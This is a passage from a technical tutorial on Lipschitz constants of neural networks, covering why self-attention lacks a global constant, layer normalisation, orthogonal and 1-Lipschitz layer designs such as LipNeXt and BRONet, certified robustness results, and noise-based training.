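Khromov and Singh also replaced a growing share of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones. The lower bound on the Lipschitz constant rose while the network could memorise the labels and fell once it couldn't. If the labels are entirely random and a network lacks the capacity to memorise them, the best it can do is give every input the same output, which makes its Lipschitz constant zero. A small constant can therefore be a sign that a network has learned nothing.

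### Why self-attention has no global constant

Self-attention replaces each vector in a sequence, called a token, with a weighted average of them all, and the weight that token i gives to token j grows with the product of the two. If the tokens are single numbers x₁, …, x_n and all the learned weights are 1, the first output is

f₁ = Σⱼ xⱼ exp(x₁xⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(x₁xⱼ).

Take the tokens 0, a and −a. Since x₁ = 0, every exponential equals 1, the three weights are equal, and f₁ = 0. If noise changes x₁ to a small number t, the output becomes

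f₁(t) = (t exp(t²) + a exp(at) − a exp(−at)) / (exp(t²) + exp(at) + exp(−at)).

At t = 0 the numerator is 0, its derivative is 1 + 2a², and the denominator is 3. The derivative of the output is therefore

(1 + 2a²)/3 = 1/3 + 2a²/3.

This is 1 for a = 1, about 67 for a = 10 and about 6,667 for a = 100. No finite L bounds it for every a, so the layer has no global Lipschitz constant.

The output is an average of the tokens, so it stays between the smallest and the largest. Its derivative is large because the output covers most of that range while the first token moves a very short distance. For a = 10, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 moves the output from 0 to 5.8. When the token reaches 0.5, the output levels off at 9.9 and the derivative has dropped to about 0.75. The output moves by about a while the token moves by only a few times 1/a, so the steepest slope grows like a².

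Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove the general result for vector tokens, any number of attention heads and any nonzero weight matrices. In their proof, the term 2a²/3 is the variance of the tokens. When one token is zero, it attends equally to all the others, and the further apart the others are, the faster its output changes as it moves away from zero. Adding bias terms doesn't solve the problem, which Kim and colleagues suggest could make training unstable when some tokens are close to zero and others are large.

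### Attention on bounded inputs

If the tokens stay within a fixed distance R of zero, attention has a finite Lipschitz constant, because its derivatives are continuous and therefore bounded on a closed, bounded set. But this constant grows with R. In the three-token example, it is at least 1/3 + 2R²/3.

The constant also depends on sequence length. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) proves that for n tokens from a bounded set, it grows no faster than √n, and that this rate is accurate for sequences of reasonable length. For very long sequences, the paper gives a bound that doesn't depend on n. With 100 tokens, √n is 10. The bound of about two million quoted in the first section instead contains the factor n(n + 1), which is 10,100. The other factors in the two bounds also differ, but much of the two million comes from that bound's dependence on sequence length.

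*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that requiring bounded inputs is not very restrictive, because the set of possible inputs is finite and therefore bounded. Images are also bounded, since their pixel values lie between 0 and 1. A Lipschitz constant therefore exists for real inputs, but it may be large. For text, additive noise moves a word's vector to a point that corresponds to no word, so the bounded set must include those points too.

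Local bounds can also account for how a token's attention is distributed. In the example, the derivative fell from 67 to 0.75 once about 99% of the first token's attention weight was on the token at 10, because the variance under those weights was then small. A bound in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) includes a term that depends on the attention distribution. On 5,000 ImageNet images, it was tighter than earlier bounds for every attention head and layer of ViT-L, a large vision transformer. These bounds apply to single attention layers, so a bound for the whole network also has to include everything between those layers.

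### Layer normalisation

Transformers also use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean μ of a token's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation σ, then usually applies a learned scale and shift. *LipsFormer* (2023), which introduces a vision transformer built from Lipschitz components, shows that the Jacobian of layer normalisation grows without limit as σ approaches zero.

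For example, normalisation without the learned scale and shift maps the token (1.001, 0.999), which has σ = 0.001, to (1, −1). It maps the swapped token (0.999, 1.001) to (−1, 1). The inputs are 0.0028 apart and the outputs are 2.83 apart, so normalisation multiplies the distance by 1,000. Entries closer together would give a larger factor.

In practice, programs divide by √(σ² + ε), where ε is a small positive number. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that adding ε gives the operation a finite global Lipschitz constant. With ε = 0.00001, a common choice, the two outputs above are only 0.85 apart, and the factor falls from 1,000 to about 300.

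*Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) gives the Lipschitz constant of layer normalization as N/√ε times the largest learned scale, for tokens with N entries. The factor N is unnecessary. Subtracting the mean never increases distances, and the division amplifies a small change by at most 1/√(σ² + ε), where σ² is the variance of the token's entries, and so by at most 1/√ε. With ε = 0.00001, a scale of 1 and N = 768, the constant is about 316, whereas the published formula gives about 243,000.

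Even a constant of 316 is large for one layer, and a global bound must cover nearly constant tokens even if real inputs never produce them. If ε is zero, there is no finite constant. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* that LipsFormer's official code sets ε to zero in one of its normalisation steps, which may make a Lipschitz bound impossible.

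Layer normalisation also has a stabilising effect. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) shows that its outputs lie on an ellipsoid, so they can't become arbitrarily large. With a scale of 1 and no shift, a token with 768 entries has a length of at most √768, or about 28, after normalisation, however large it was before.

Many transformers apply layer normalisation directly before attention. If ε is positive, the normalisation has a finite Lipschitz constant and bounded outputs. Attention is Lipschitz on bounded inputs, so the two steps together have a finite global constant for any fixed sequence length, even though attention alone has none. The theorem of Kim and colleagues therefore doesn't show that every complete transformer lacks a Lipschitz constant. Transformers of this design have a finite constant, but it may be extremely large, as it is for convolutional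 networks.

### Does a large constant predict fragility?

Liang and Huang (2021), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, prove that large layer norms do not necessarily lead to a large global Lipschitz constant, and that a large global constant does not necessarily lead to a large local constant around real images. They therefore dispute the common view that large layer norms make a network easy to fool, since that view assumes both implications.

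The diagonal network in the previous section, with layers of norm 10 and a true constant of 1, breaks the first step. The gap between the layer norms and the true constant can also be arbitrarily large. Suppose a network's first layer multiplies a single number by a positive constant K and applies a ReLU, and its second layer multiplies the result by −K and applies another ReLU. The first ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the second always receives zero or less and outputs zero. Both layers have norm K, but the network's Lipschitz constant is 0 for every K.

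A large global constant can also be harmless if the steep part of the function lies far from the data. Suppose all images of one class lie at −1 or below on a line and all images of the other lie at 1 or above. A score that rises from 0 to 1 between −0.001 and 0.001 has a constant of 500, but no disturbance shorter than 0.999 changes any label. Liang and Huang prove that if the classes are far enough apart, a neural network can classify every image correctly under attack and still have an arbitrarily large constant.

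One study trained four types of convolutional network on CIFAR-10, reduced the layer norms in several ways, and attacked each network by changing every pixel value by up to 1/255. The results varied by architecture. Limiting the singular values of VGG-11's layers to 0.5 lowered its accuracy under attack from 60.2% to 48.8%, but a limit of 1.5 raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 37.0% to 43.2%. When the attack could change each value by 4/255 or more, none of the methods gave meaningful protection.

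In the same study, networks trained on adversarial examples resisted attacks much better than ordinary networks, even though their layer norms were similar or larger. Small layer norms are therefore not necessary for robustness.

These results are weaker evidence about the Euclidean bound. The attacks limited the change to each pixel value rather than the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the comparison with adversarially trained networks used a layer norm that matches this kind of attack, not the spectral norm. Liang and Huang also tested a network built from layers with a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of 1, and it was only 8.4% accurate when each pixel value could change by 8/255. On a CIFAR-10 image, such a change can have a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, about 12 times the usual certified radius of 36/255, so a certificate at that radius does not cover it.

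Newhouse and colleagues ran a more direct test, using Euclidean attacks on two CIFAR-10 networks that were both about 45% accurate on clean images. The networks' Lipschitz bounds were 15.2 and 7,618.8 in a rescaled Euclidean norm. As the attacks grew stronger, the network with the lower bound stayed more accurate. This supports a link between the bound and robustness, but the networks also used different optimisers and methods for limiting the weights, so the bound may not explain the whole difference.

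One transformer in the same paper has a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴, yet its largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 for an ordinary transformer of equal accuracy. The small activations suggest that the network operates far from the worst case the bound allows, although they don't measure its sensitivity to noise.

A large upper bound therefore does not settle whether a network is fragile. A steep slope close to an image is much better evidence of fragility, provided that it affects the gap between the top two scores and is steep relative to the margin, as in the ResNet-56 example. Liang and Huang likewise conclude that the relevant constant is the local one around real images.

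### Image encoders

A large change in an image encoder's features can do harm even if it crosses no class boundary. CLIP, for example, maps images and captions to vectors called embeddings, so that an image's embedding lies close to that of a caption describing it. Other systems use these embeddings to search for images, classify them, or supply a language model with visual input. An attacker who doesn't know how a later system will use the embedding can still look for a small w that makes ‖Φ(x + w) − Φ(x)‖ as large as possible.

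Even a moderate Lipschitz constant can be harmful. Embeddings are usually scaled to length 1 before they are compared, so two unrelated ones at right angles are only 1.41 apart. If the constant is about 2.8, noise of length 0.5 could turn one into the other. The scaling can also amplify noise, as layer normalisation can, because dividing a vector by its length magnifies small changes by up to one over that length. Very short embeddings are therefore unstable.

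FARE, a method from 2024 for fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder, penalises this displacement directly. For each training image, it searches for a small change w that maximises

‖Φ(x + w) − Φ₀(x)‖²,

where Φ₀ is the original encoder and Φ the one in training, and then adjusts Φ to reduce this value. Comparing with the original embedding keeps Φ close to Φ₀ on clean images, so systems built for CLIP can continue to use it. The method needs no labels.

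If the true maximum for an image is η² and w = 0 is one of the allowed changes, then Φ(x + w) and Φ(x) both lie within η of Φ₀(x), so by the triangle inequality the embedding moves by at most 2η. But the search may miss the worst change, so the value it finds is only a lower bound on η², and it gives no guarantee for images outside the training set. FARE also limits the change to each pixel value, not the Euclidean length of the whole change. On a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, a limit of 2/255 per value allows a Euclidean length of up to 3.04. This fine-tuning can make an encoder harder to attack, but it doesn't provide a Lipschitz constant.

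## How are networks built so that the bound holds by design?

If every layer of a network is kept nonexpansive, the product bound never exceeds 1, whatever the network learns. A designer can add a penalty to the loss for weights that break this condition, give each layer a formula that turns any numbers into permitted weights, or use an optimiser that moves only from one permitted matrix to another.

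A product bound of 1 can still be loose. The diagonal network from the section on computing the constant has layers diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10). Dividing each by its spectral norm gives diag(1, 0.01) and diag(0.01, 1). This lowers the product bound from 100 to 1, but it also lowers the true constant from 1 to 0.01. The scores can then change only a hundredth as fast as the bound allows, so the certified radii are about 100 times smaller than they could be.

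### Why orthogonal layers keep the bound tight

An orthogonal matrix Q, which satisfies QᵀQ = I, preserves the length of every vector because ‖Qx‖² = xᵀQᵀQx = ‖x‖². All its singular values are therefore 1. A chain of orthogonal matrices also preserves length, so its product bound of 1 is exact.

The activation can still shorten vectors. ReLU sets negative entries to zero, so a ReLU network needs two neurons to compute the absolute value, as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The incoming weights (1, −1) and the outgoing weights (1, 1) each have spectral norm √2, so the product bound is 2, although |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1. To lower the bound to 1, this network would have to halve its output.

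Sorting avoids the loss. GroupSort, which Anil, Lucas and Grosse introduced in 2019, divides the entries into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it maps (a, b) to (max(a, b), min(a, b)), and many papers call it MaxMin. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so away from ties its Jacobian is a permutation matrix, which is orthogonal. A sorting network can produce |x| in three steps, each with spectral norm or Lipschitz constant 1:

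- Map x to (x, −x)/√2.
- Sort the pair, which gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2.
- Subtract the second entry from the first and divide by √2, which gives |x|.

Hu and colleagues' LipNeXt networks use a simpler activation, β-Abs, which takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the entries and leaves the rest unchanged. With β = 0.5 it is as expressive as MaxMin. Rotating a pair (a, b) by 45 degrees gives its difference and its sum, each divided by √2. Taking the absolute value of the difference and rotating back gives the maximum and minimum of a and b.

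The choice among four activations made little difference to LipNeXt's certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 36/255, the accuracy was 73.2% with β = 0.75, 72.9% with β = 0.5, 72.7% with MaxMin and 72.5% with β = 1.

### Penalties in the loss

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add a penalty to the loss for each weight matrix W:

(β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖²_F.

Here ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm and β now sets the strength of the penalty. For a square W, the penalty is zero exactly when W is orthogonal.

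Brau and colleagues point out that gradient descent on this penalty alone, with β and the learning rate both 1/2, is the same as a known algorithm for finding an orthogonal matrix. Each step replaces a singular value σ with 1.5σ − 0.5σ³. A singular value that starts at 0.5 becomes 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and then 0.999.

During training, however, the weights change after every batch, and running the algorithm to convergence each time would take too much computation. The penalty also has zero slope at σ = 1, so even a small gradient from the classification loss can push a singular value above 1. If the largest singular value in each of 20 layers settles at 1.05, the product bound is 2.65. Radii computed with L = 1 would then be 2.65 times as large as this bound supports.

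Training can also penalize the product bound itself. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* that this can remove much of the bound's looseness, because some changes to the weights lower the bound without changing the function. For example, dividing a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged. In the diagonal network, doing this with a factor of 10 for the first neuron and 0.1 for the second turns both matrices into the identity, so the product bound falls from 100 to the true Lipschitz constant of 1.

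Kuang and colleagues also searched for the best rescaling of a small trained digit classifier. This lowered the product bound from 26.8 to 21.9 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE gave a bound of 17.9 but took almost five minutes.

Their training method adds μ times the product bound to the loss. It periodically multiplies μ by the ratio of the current bound to its target, so the penalty strengthens whenever the bound exceeds the target. They pair this method with an activation that replaces each number x with cos x and sin x. The derivatives are −sin x and cos x, whose squares add to 1, so the activation preserves the length of very small changes.

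On MNIST, this combination had the lowest training loss at seven of ten target constants between 10 and 100. CPL, one of the residual layers described below, had the lowest loss at the three smallest. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and target, so the lower training losses made little practical difference to accuracy. Kuang and colleagues did not compare certified radii.

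They also trained autoencoders, which compress an image to a few numbers and reconstruct it. Their reconstruction errors were 12–24% lower than those of principal component analysis, the best linear compression. The other constrained networks barely beat principal component analysis or did worse. These autoencoders are nonexpansive only in a norm that they learn from the data, so they could still amplify noise in the Euclidean norm.

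### Constrained layers

A constrained layer stores a matrix θ that training can change freely, but multiplies its input by Φ(θ), a matrix whose spectral norm is at most 1 for any θ. CPL and SLL constrain the layer together with its activation. In the table, A = θ − θᵀ, and D and T are diagonal matrices.

| Layer | Formula | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | θ/‖θ‖ | Largest singular value is 1 |
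| AOL | θD^(−1/2) | No singular value exceeds 1 |
| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | Orthogonal |
| SOC | exp(A), from a truncated series | Nearly orthogonal |
| BRO | I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ | Orthogonal |
| CPL and SLL | x − 2WT⁻¹ReLU(Wᵀx + b) | Nonlinear and 1-Lipschitz |

Spectral normalisation divides the whole matrix by one number, so it shrinks small singular values along with the largest. This made the diagonal network's bound loose. The method also requires the spectral norm, which the usual power method underestimates.

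Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) rescale each column separately. The entry of D for column i is

D_i = Σⱼ |(θᵀθ)ᵢⱼ|,

which adds the column's squared length to the absolute values of its inner products with the other columns. The columns of diag(10, 0.1) are already perpendicular, so AOL simply scales each to length 1 and returns the identity matrix.

To prove that AOL is 1-Lipschitz, let B = θᵀθ and v = D^(−1/2)x. Then

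‖θv‖² = Σᵢⱼ Bᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ ≤ Σᵢⱼ |Bᵢⱼ|(vᵢ² + vⱼ²)/2 = Σᵢ D_i vᵢ² = ‖x‖².

The inequality holds because |vᵢvⱼ| is at most the average of vᵢ² and vⱼ². The next step uses the symmetry of B. The proof requires only sums of absolute values, so AOL doesn't need to estimate a spectral norm.

The Cayley transform and the exponential both start from A = θ − θᵀ, which is skew-symmetric (Aᵀ = −A). The exponential is the series exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …. Transposing it gives exp(−A), which is its inverse, so exp(A) is orthogonal. Transposing the Cayley transform also gives its inverse, so it is orthogonal too.

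In two dimensions, A contains a single number a and its negative. The exponential is then a rotation by a radians, and the Cayley transform is a rotation by 2 arctan(a) in the opposite direction. For a = 1, the angles are about 57 and 90 degrees.

Cutting the series short breaks orthogonality. With a = 1, the matrix I + A + A²/2 lengthens every vector by 11.8%. Skew orthogonal convolutions (SOC), which apply the series to convolutions, therefore need more terms, and each extra term makes the layer slower.

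A block reflector (BRO) uses a θ with fewer columns than rows. The matrix P = θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ projects a vector onto the subspace that the columns span. The layer I − 2P reverses the part of the input inside this subspace and keeps the rest. Since projecting twice is the same as projecting once, P² = P and

(I − 2P)ᵀ(I − 2P) = I − 4P + 4P² = I.

For example, if θ is the single column (1, 1), the layer maps (3, 1) to (−1, −3), which has the same length. If θ were square and invertible, P would be the identity and the layer would always be −I, so training could not change it.

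For convolutions, the Cayley and BRO layers apply these formulas to the small matrix at each frequency of the Fourier transform. The resulting kernel is generally as large as the image, so the network multiplies in the frequency domain, which requires a Fourier transform and its inverse in every layer. AOL doesn't need these transforms because it rescales an ordinary small kernel.

### Residual layers that cannot amplify

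Ordinary skip connections add a layer's output to its input, which can double a disturbance. Convex potential layers (CPL) and SDP-based Lipschitz layers (SLL) subtract instead:

x − 2WT⁻¹ReLU(Wᵀx + b).

CPL and SLL both use a positive diagonal matrix T for which ‖Wv‖² ≤ Σ Tᵢvᵢ² for every v. CPL sets every Tᵢ to ‖W‖², the squared spectral norm of W, so the inequality holds by the definition of that norm. SLL uses the AOL formula for T, with extra trainable scales.

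Suppose two inputs differ by δ. The values entering the ReLU differ by a = Wᵀδ, and the values leaving it differ by some vector r. The squared distance between the outputs is

‖δ − 2WT⁻¹r‖² = ‖δ‖² − 4Σ aᵢrᵢ/Tᵢ + 4‖WT⁻¹r‖².

The condition on T limits the last term to 4Σ rᵢ²/Tᵢ, so the total is at most

‖δ‖² − 4Σ rᵢ(aᵢ − rᵢ)/Tᵢ.

As in LipSDP, each rᵢ lies between 0 and aᵢ, so rᵢ(aᵢ − rᵢ) is never negative. The outputs are therefore no further apart than the inputs.

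For a scalar input with W = T = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2ReLU(x) = −|x|. Its slope is always 1 or −1, so it preserves length even though it contains a ReLU. The ordinary residual layer x + ReLU(x) has a slope of 2 for positive inputs.

### Updates along the orthogonal matrices

LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues introduced in January 2026, stores orthogonal matrices directly and uses an optimiser that keeps them orthogonal. An ordinary gradient step adds a multiple of the gradient G to the current matrix X, and the result generally isn't orthogonal. LipNeXt multiplies X by an orthogonal matrix instead:

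X_new = X exp(−ηS), where S = (XᵀG − GᵀX)/2,

and η is the learning rate. S is skew-symmetric, so the exponential is orthogonal and so is the product. This update keeps the part of the gradient that rotates X and discards the part that would stretch it. In practice, LipNeXt replaces G with running averages from Adam, a standard optimiser.

LipNeXt approximates the matrix exponential when the exponent is small, because computing it in full at every step would be slow. The exponent is usually small because large models train with learning rates of about 0.001. If the exponent's Frobenius norm is below 0.05, LipNeXt keeps only the terms of the power series up to the square. It adds the cubic and quartic terms for norms from 0.05 up to 1, and computes the full exponential once the norm reaches 1.

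The leftover error can accumulate over many updates. At the 0.05 threshold, one update lengthens a vector by at most about 0.00002%. In the worst case, 10,000 updates would add 0.2% to a matrix's norm, and 32 matrices with this error would together amplify a disturbance by about 6%. LipNeXt therefore resets every singular value to 1 after each pass through the training data.

LipNeXt also regularly moves its weights halfway back to an earlier version, which makes training steadier. Averaging the two versions directly would break orthogonality. For example, averaging the identity with a 90-degree rotation shortens every vector by 29%. LipNeXt instead halves the accumulated exponent, which in this example gives a 45-degree rotation. Removing either this step or the reset lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 by just under one percentage point.

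### Spatial shifts in place of convolutions

Brau and colleagues know of no update that keeps a convolution kernel 1-Lipschitz in this way, so LipNeXt has no convolutions. It mixes information between positions by shifting channels, the features that a network stores at each position of an image.

LipNeXt first mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix R. It then shifts a different sixteenth of them by one position in each of the four directions, leaves the other three-quarters in place, and reverses the mixing with Rᵀ. Values shifted past one edge reappear at the opposite edge, so the shifts only permute the entries and preserve length.

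Hu and colleagues justify this design with a theorem that a single-channel convolution with this wrap-around preserves length only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. In one dimension, suppose that a kernel's first and last nonzero entries are k₀ and k_m, with m at least 1. To preserve length, the kernel must be orthogonal to every shifted copy of itself. But when the copy is shifted by m places, only k₀ and k_m overlap, so the inner product is k₀k_m, which isn't zero. The kernel can therefore have only one nonzero entry, which must be 1 or −1.

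This argument requires the kernel to be small compared with the image. On a ring of three positions, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) preserves length although it isn't a shift. Hu and colleagues state the theorem without this restriction, but the mistake doesn't affect LipNeXt's bound, since shifts preserve length in any case.

After the shifts, each block multiplies the channels by another orthogonal matrix, adds a bias and applies β-Abs. Each block also begins by adding a learned pattern that marks positions. The pattern is the same for all inputs, so adding it doesn't change the distance between two inputs' representations. At the end of the network, LipNeXt takes the Euclidean norm of each channel over all positions, which is 1-Lipschitz by the reverse triangle inequality.

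Without the shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting every channel also lowered it, to 67.4%, perhaps because no channel then kept the original positions.

### Losses that enlarge the margin

A small Lipschitz constant L is useless for certification if the margins are tiny, so training also has to enlarge the margin M. To certify a radius ε, the target for M is √2Lε, which is about 0.2 for L = 1 and ε = 36/255.

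The hinge loss max(0, √2Lε − M) penalises any margin M below √2Lε. Suppose √2Lε is 0.2, the correct class scores 1.0 and the next highest scores 0.9. The margin is 0.1, so the hinge loss is also 0.1. The loss reaches zero when the margin reaches 0.2, and from then on the image no longer affects training.

Another approach subtracts an offset of √2Lε from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy loss. In the same example, the correct class now scores 0.8 against 0.9, so the loss is computed as if the network had misclassified the image, even though it classified it correctly. This loss also divides the scores by a number called the temperature. Brau and colleagues note that raising it improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

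GloRo, a training method from 2021, adds an extra class meaning "not certified", whose score is the highest competing score plus √2Lε. If the predicted class still scores highest, the image has a certified radius of at least ε. A later version, EMMA, adjusts the offsets for each image according to which competitors are close, and LipNeXt is trained with EMMA. BRONet, a convolutional network built from BRO layers, uses a loss that puts less emphasis on enlarging margins that are already large.

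### Results for image classifiers

Hu and colleagues compared LipNeXt with earlier networks on ImageNet. LiResNet, the oldest of these, estimates the Lipschitz constant of each block and penalises the product of these constants. Some BRONet results use extra training images generated by a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
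| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% |

Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt leads by 3 percentage points at this radius, but that lead is only over BRONet trained without generated images. BRONet trained with them comes within 0.5 points of the largest LipNeXt, with less than a twentieth of its parameters. Because the two designs differ in size and training data, we can't tell from these results how much of the difference comes from the architecture.

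Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters for a radius of 1. It certified 22.4% of the test images, with a clean accuracy of 41.0%, while a LiResNet certified 14.2%, with a clean accuracy of 18.8%. The clean accuracy of 57.0% belongs to a different LipNeXt. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of length 1 spread evenly over the image shifts each colour value by about two-thirds of a brightness step.

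Generated images made a larger difference on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, 68 million parameters | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| BRONet, 68 million parameters | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 54.9% |

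Seven earlier methods that all used generated images had certified accuracies from 76.4% to 78.3% at 36/255. Generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 7.7 points, about four times the spread among those methods. The training data can therefore matter more than the choice of layer once a network has a reasonable 1-Lipschitz layer.

The preferred design also depends on the radius. Trained without generated images, an AOL network certified 49.0% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 108/255, more than any LipNeXt trained on the same data, but its clean accuracy was only 71.6%.

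LipNeXt's main practical advantage is that it can train in bfloat16, a low-precision format. But LiResNet sometimes overflowed in bfloat16, and BRONet's Fourier transforms require complex numbers. On eight H100 processors, one pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for the LipNeXt with 1 billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for the BRONet with 86 million.

LipNeXt is the newest of the classifier designs that Brau and colleagues cover in their tutorial.

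### Segmentation

A segmentation network assigns a class, such as "road" or "pedestrian", to every pixel. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) built 1-Lipschitz networks for this task and used the bound to limit how many pixels' predicted classes an attacker can change at once.

Each correctly classified pixel has its own certified radius R, computed from its margin as usual. To misclassify that pixel, an attacker must change its scores by at least LR. Different pixels have separate scores, so the squared changes add up, and the bound limits their total to (Lε)² for a disturbance of length ε. An attacker can therefore misclassify a set of pixels only if the sum of their R² is at most ε². The maximum number of misclassified pixels is found by adding up R² in order of increasing radius and stopping before the sum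 exceeds ε². Pixels that are already wrong have a radius of zero and are included in this count.

Suppose an image has 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, all classified correctly with a radius of R = 0.05, and ε = 36/255. Certifying each pixel separately would certify none of them, because every radius is below ε. But ε²/R² is about 7.97, so the attacker can change the classification of at most 7 pixels. If every radius were 0.001, the limit would be about 19,900 pixels, or 1.9% of the image.

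The method assumes that an attacker can change the scores by any vector of length at most Lε, so the true damage may be smaller. Massena and colleagues report that the method certifies street scenes of this size in less than 0.1 seconds. They found it about 600 times faster than randomised smoothing, with comparable certificates.

### Transformers with enforced constants

Orthogonal weights alone don't give a transformer a Lipschitz bound, because dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant. In July 2025, Newhouse and colleagues obtained a bound by limiting the size of the activations. They capped the size of the word vectors that enter the network, removed layer normalisation, and calculated how large the activations could become in each layer. Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on bounded inputs, so these limits give a bound for the whole network.

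They also changed attention and skip connections. Attention usually divides the dot products of d-dimensional vectors by √d, but theirs divides by d, which makes it less sensitive. Each skip connection takes a weighted average of the input and the block's output instead of their sum, so the result is nonexpansive if the block is.

Newhouse and colleagues limit the norm of each weight matrix after every training step. They can do this with spectral normalisation or with a spectral soft cap, which changes each singular value σ to y = σ − ασ³ and then to y + αy³. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 0.5 stays at about 0.5, while 2 falls to 1.37. The cap works with Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a known maximum spectral norm, so they can choose α just large enough to cancel the growth from each update.

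Their constants apply to a metric that takes the root mean square of the change in each token's vector and then the largest of these values over all tokens, rather than the Euclidean norm of the whole change. For a text of n tokens whose input and output vectors have equally many entries, a constant L in this metric guarantees only a Euclidean constant of √n·L. With 1,024 tokens, a constant of 10 becomes 320.

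The table shows how often transformers with 145 million parameters correctly predicted the next token of internet text:

| Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 10¹⁰⁵ | 0.7 billion | 34.8% |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| None (unconstrained baseline) | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

The model matched the unconstrained baseline only with a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text. With a bound of 10, it was a little more than half as accurate as the baseline.

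The bound grows so quickly because the more accurate models need larger weights. In the model that matched the baseline, each matrix could have a rescaled spectral norm of up to 16. A block with two such matrices can have a constant of about 227, compared with 0.89 when the norm limit is 1. The attention bound also grows with the activations, and these effects multiply from layer to layer.

Small constants reduced performance less on an easier task. A transformer with about 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare, reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2. Its loss was also lower than that of a published baseline, although Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been well tuned. For larger tasks, Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

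## Can adding noise during training or prediction supply the bound?

The layers in the previous section keep the Lipschitz constant at 1 by restricting the weights. Adding random noise to the inputs works with any architecture and doesn't restrict the weights. Noise during training makes a network less sensitive on average but doesn't bound its Lipschitz constant. With noise during prediction, if the network's outputs are bounded, their exact average over the noise has a bounded Lipschitz constant, but a computer can only estimate that average.

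### Noise during training acts as a penalty on the Jacobian

Suppose a network f with one output learns to predict a target t from an input x, but sees x + w in place of x. The entries of w are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For small noise,

f(x + w) ≈ f(x) + g·w + ½wᵀHw,

where g is the gradient of f at x and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. Subtracting t, squaring and averaging over the noise gives, up to terms of order σ²,

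E(f(x + w) − t)² ≈ (f(x) − t)² + σ²‖g‖² + σ²(f(x) − t) tr H,

where tr H is the sum of the diagonal entries of H.

The first term is the ordinary loss and the second penalises steep slopes. The third has no lower bound, so minimising this expression directly could fail. Bishop (1995) showed in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* that training does not need the second derivatives in the third term. Under squared loss, the best prediction for an input is the average of its possible targets. Near the minimum, f(x) − t therefore averages to roughly zero and the third term nearly vanishes.

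The remaining terms are the ordinary loss and a penalty of σ²‖g‖², or σ²‖J(x)‖²_F for a network with several outputs. To first order, this penalty equals the mean-square change in the output under Gaussian noise.

For a linear function the result is exact, because H is zero. Suppose the data follow t = 100x, where x is a single number with a mean square of 1. Without noise, the best slope is 100. With σ = 0.5, the best slope a minimises (100 − a)² + 0.25a², which gives a = 80. The noise lowers the Lipschitz constant by only a fifth, and steeper data would give a larger constant at the same noise level, so fixing σ does not guarantee any particular L.

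The expansion breaks down for larger noise. *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input Data* (Reed, Marks and Oh, 1992) describes the effect as replacing the target function with its convolution with the noise density, which blurs it. Strictly, this requires clean inputs that are spread evenly. The paper also points out that training needs many more examples to average out the noise. An explicit penalty avoids this need, and *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (Bishop, 1995) recommends explicit regularisation over noise for most practical applications.

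### Contractive autoencoders

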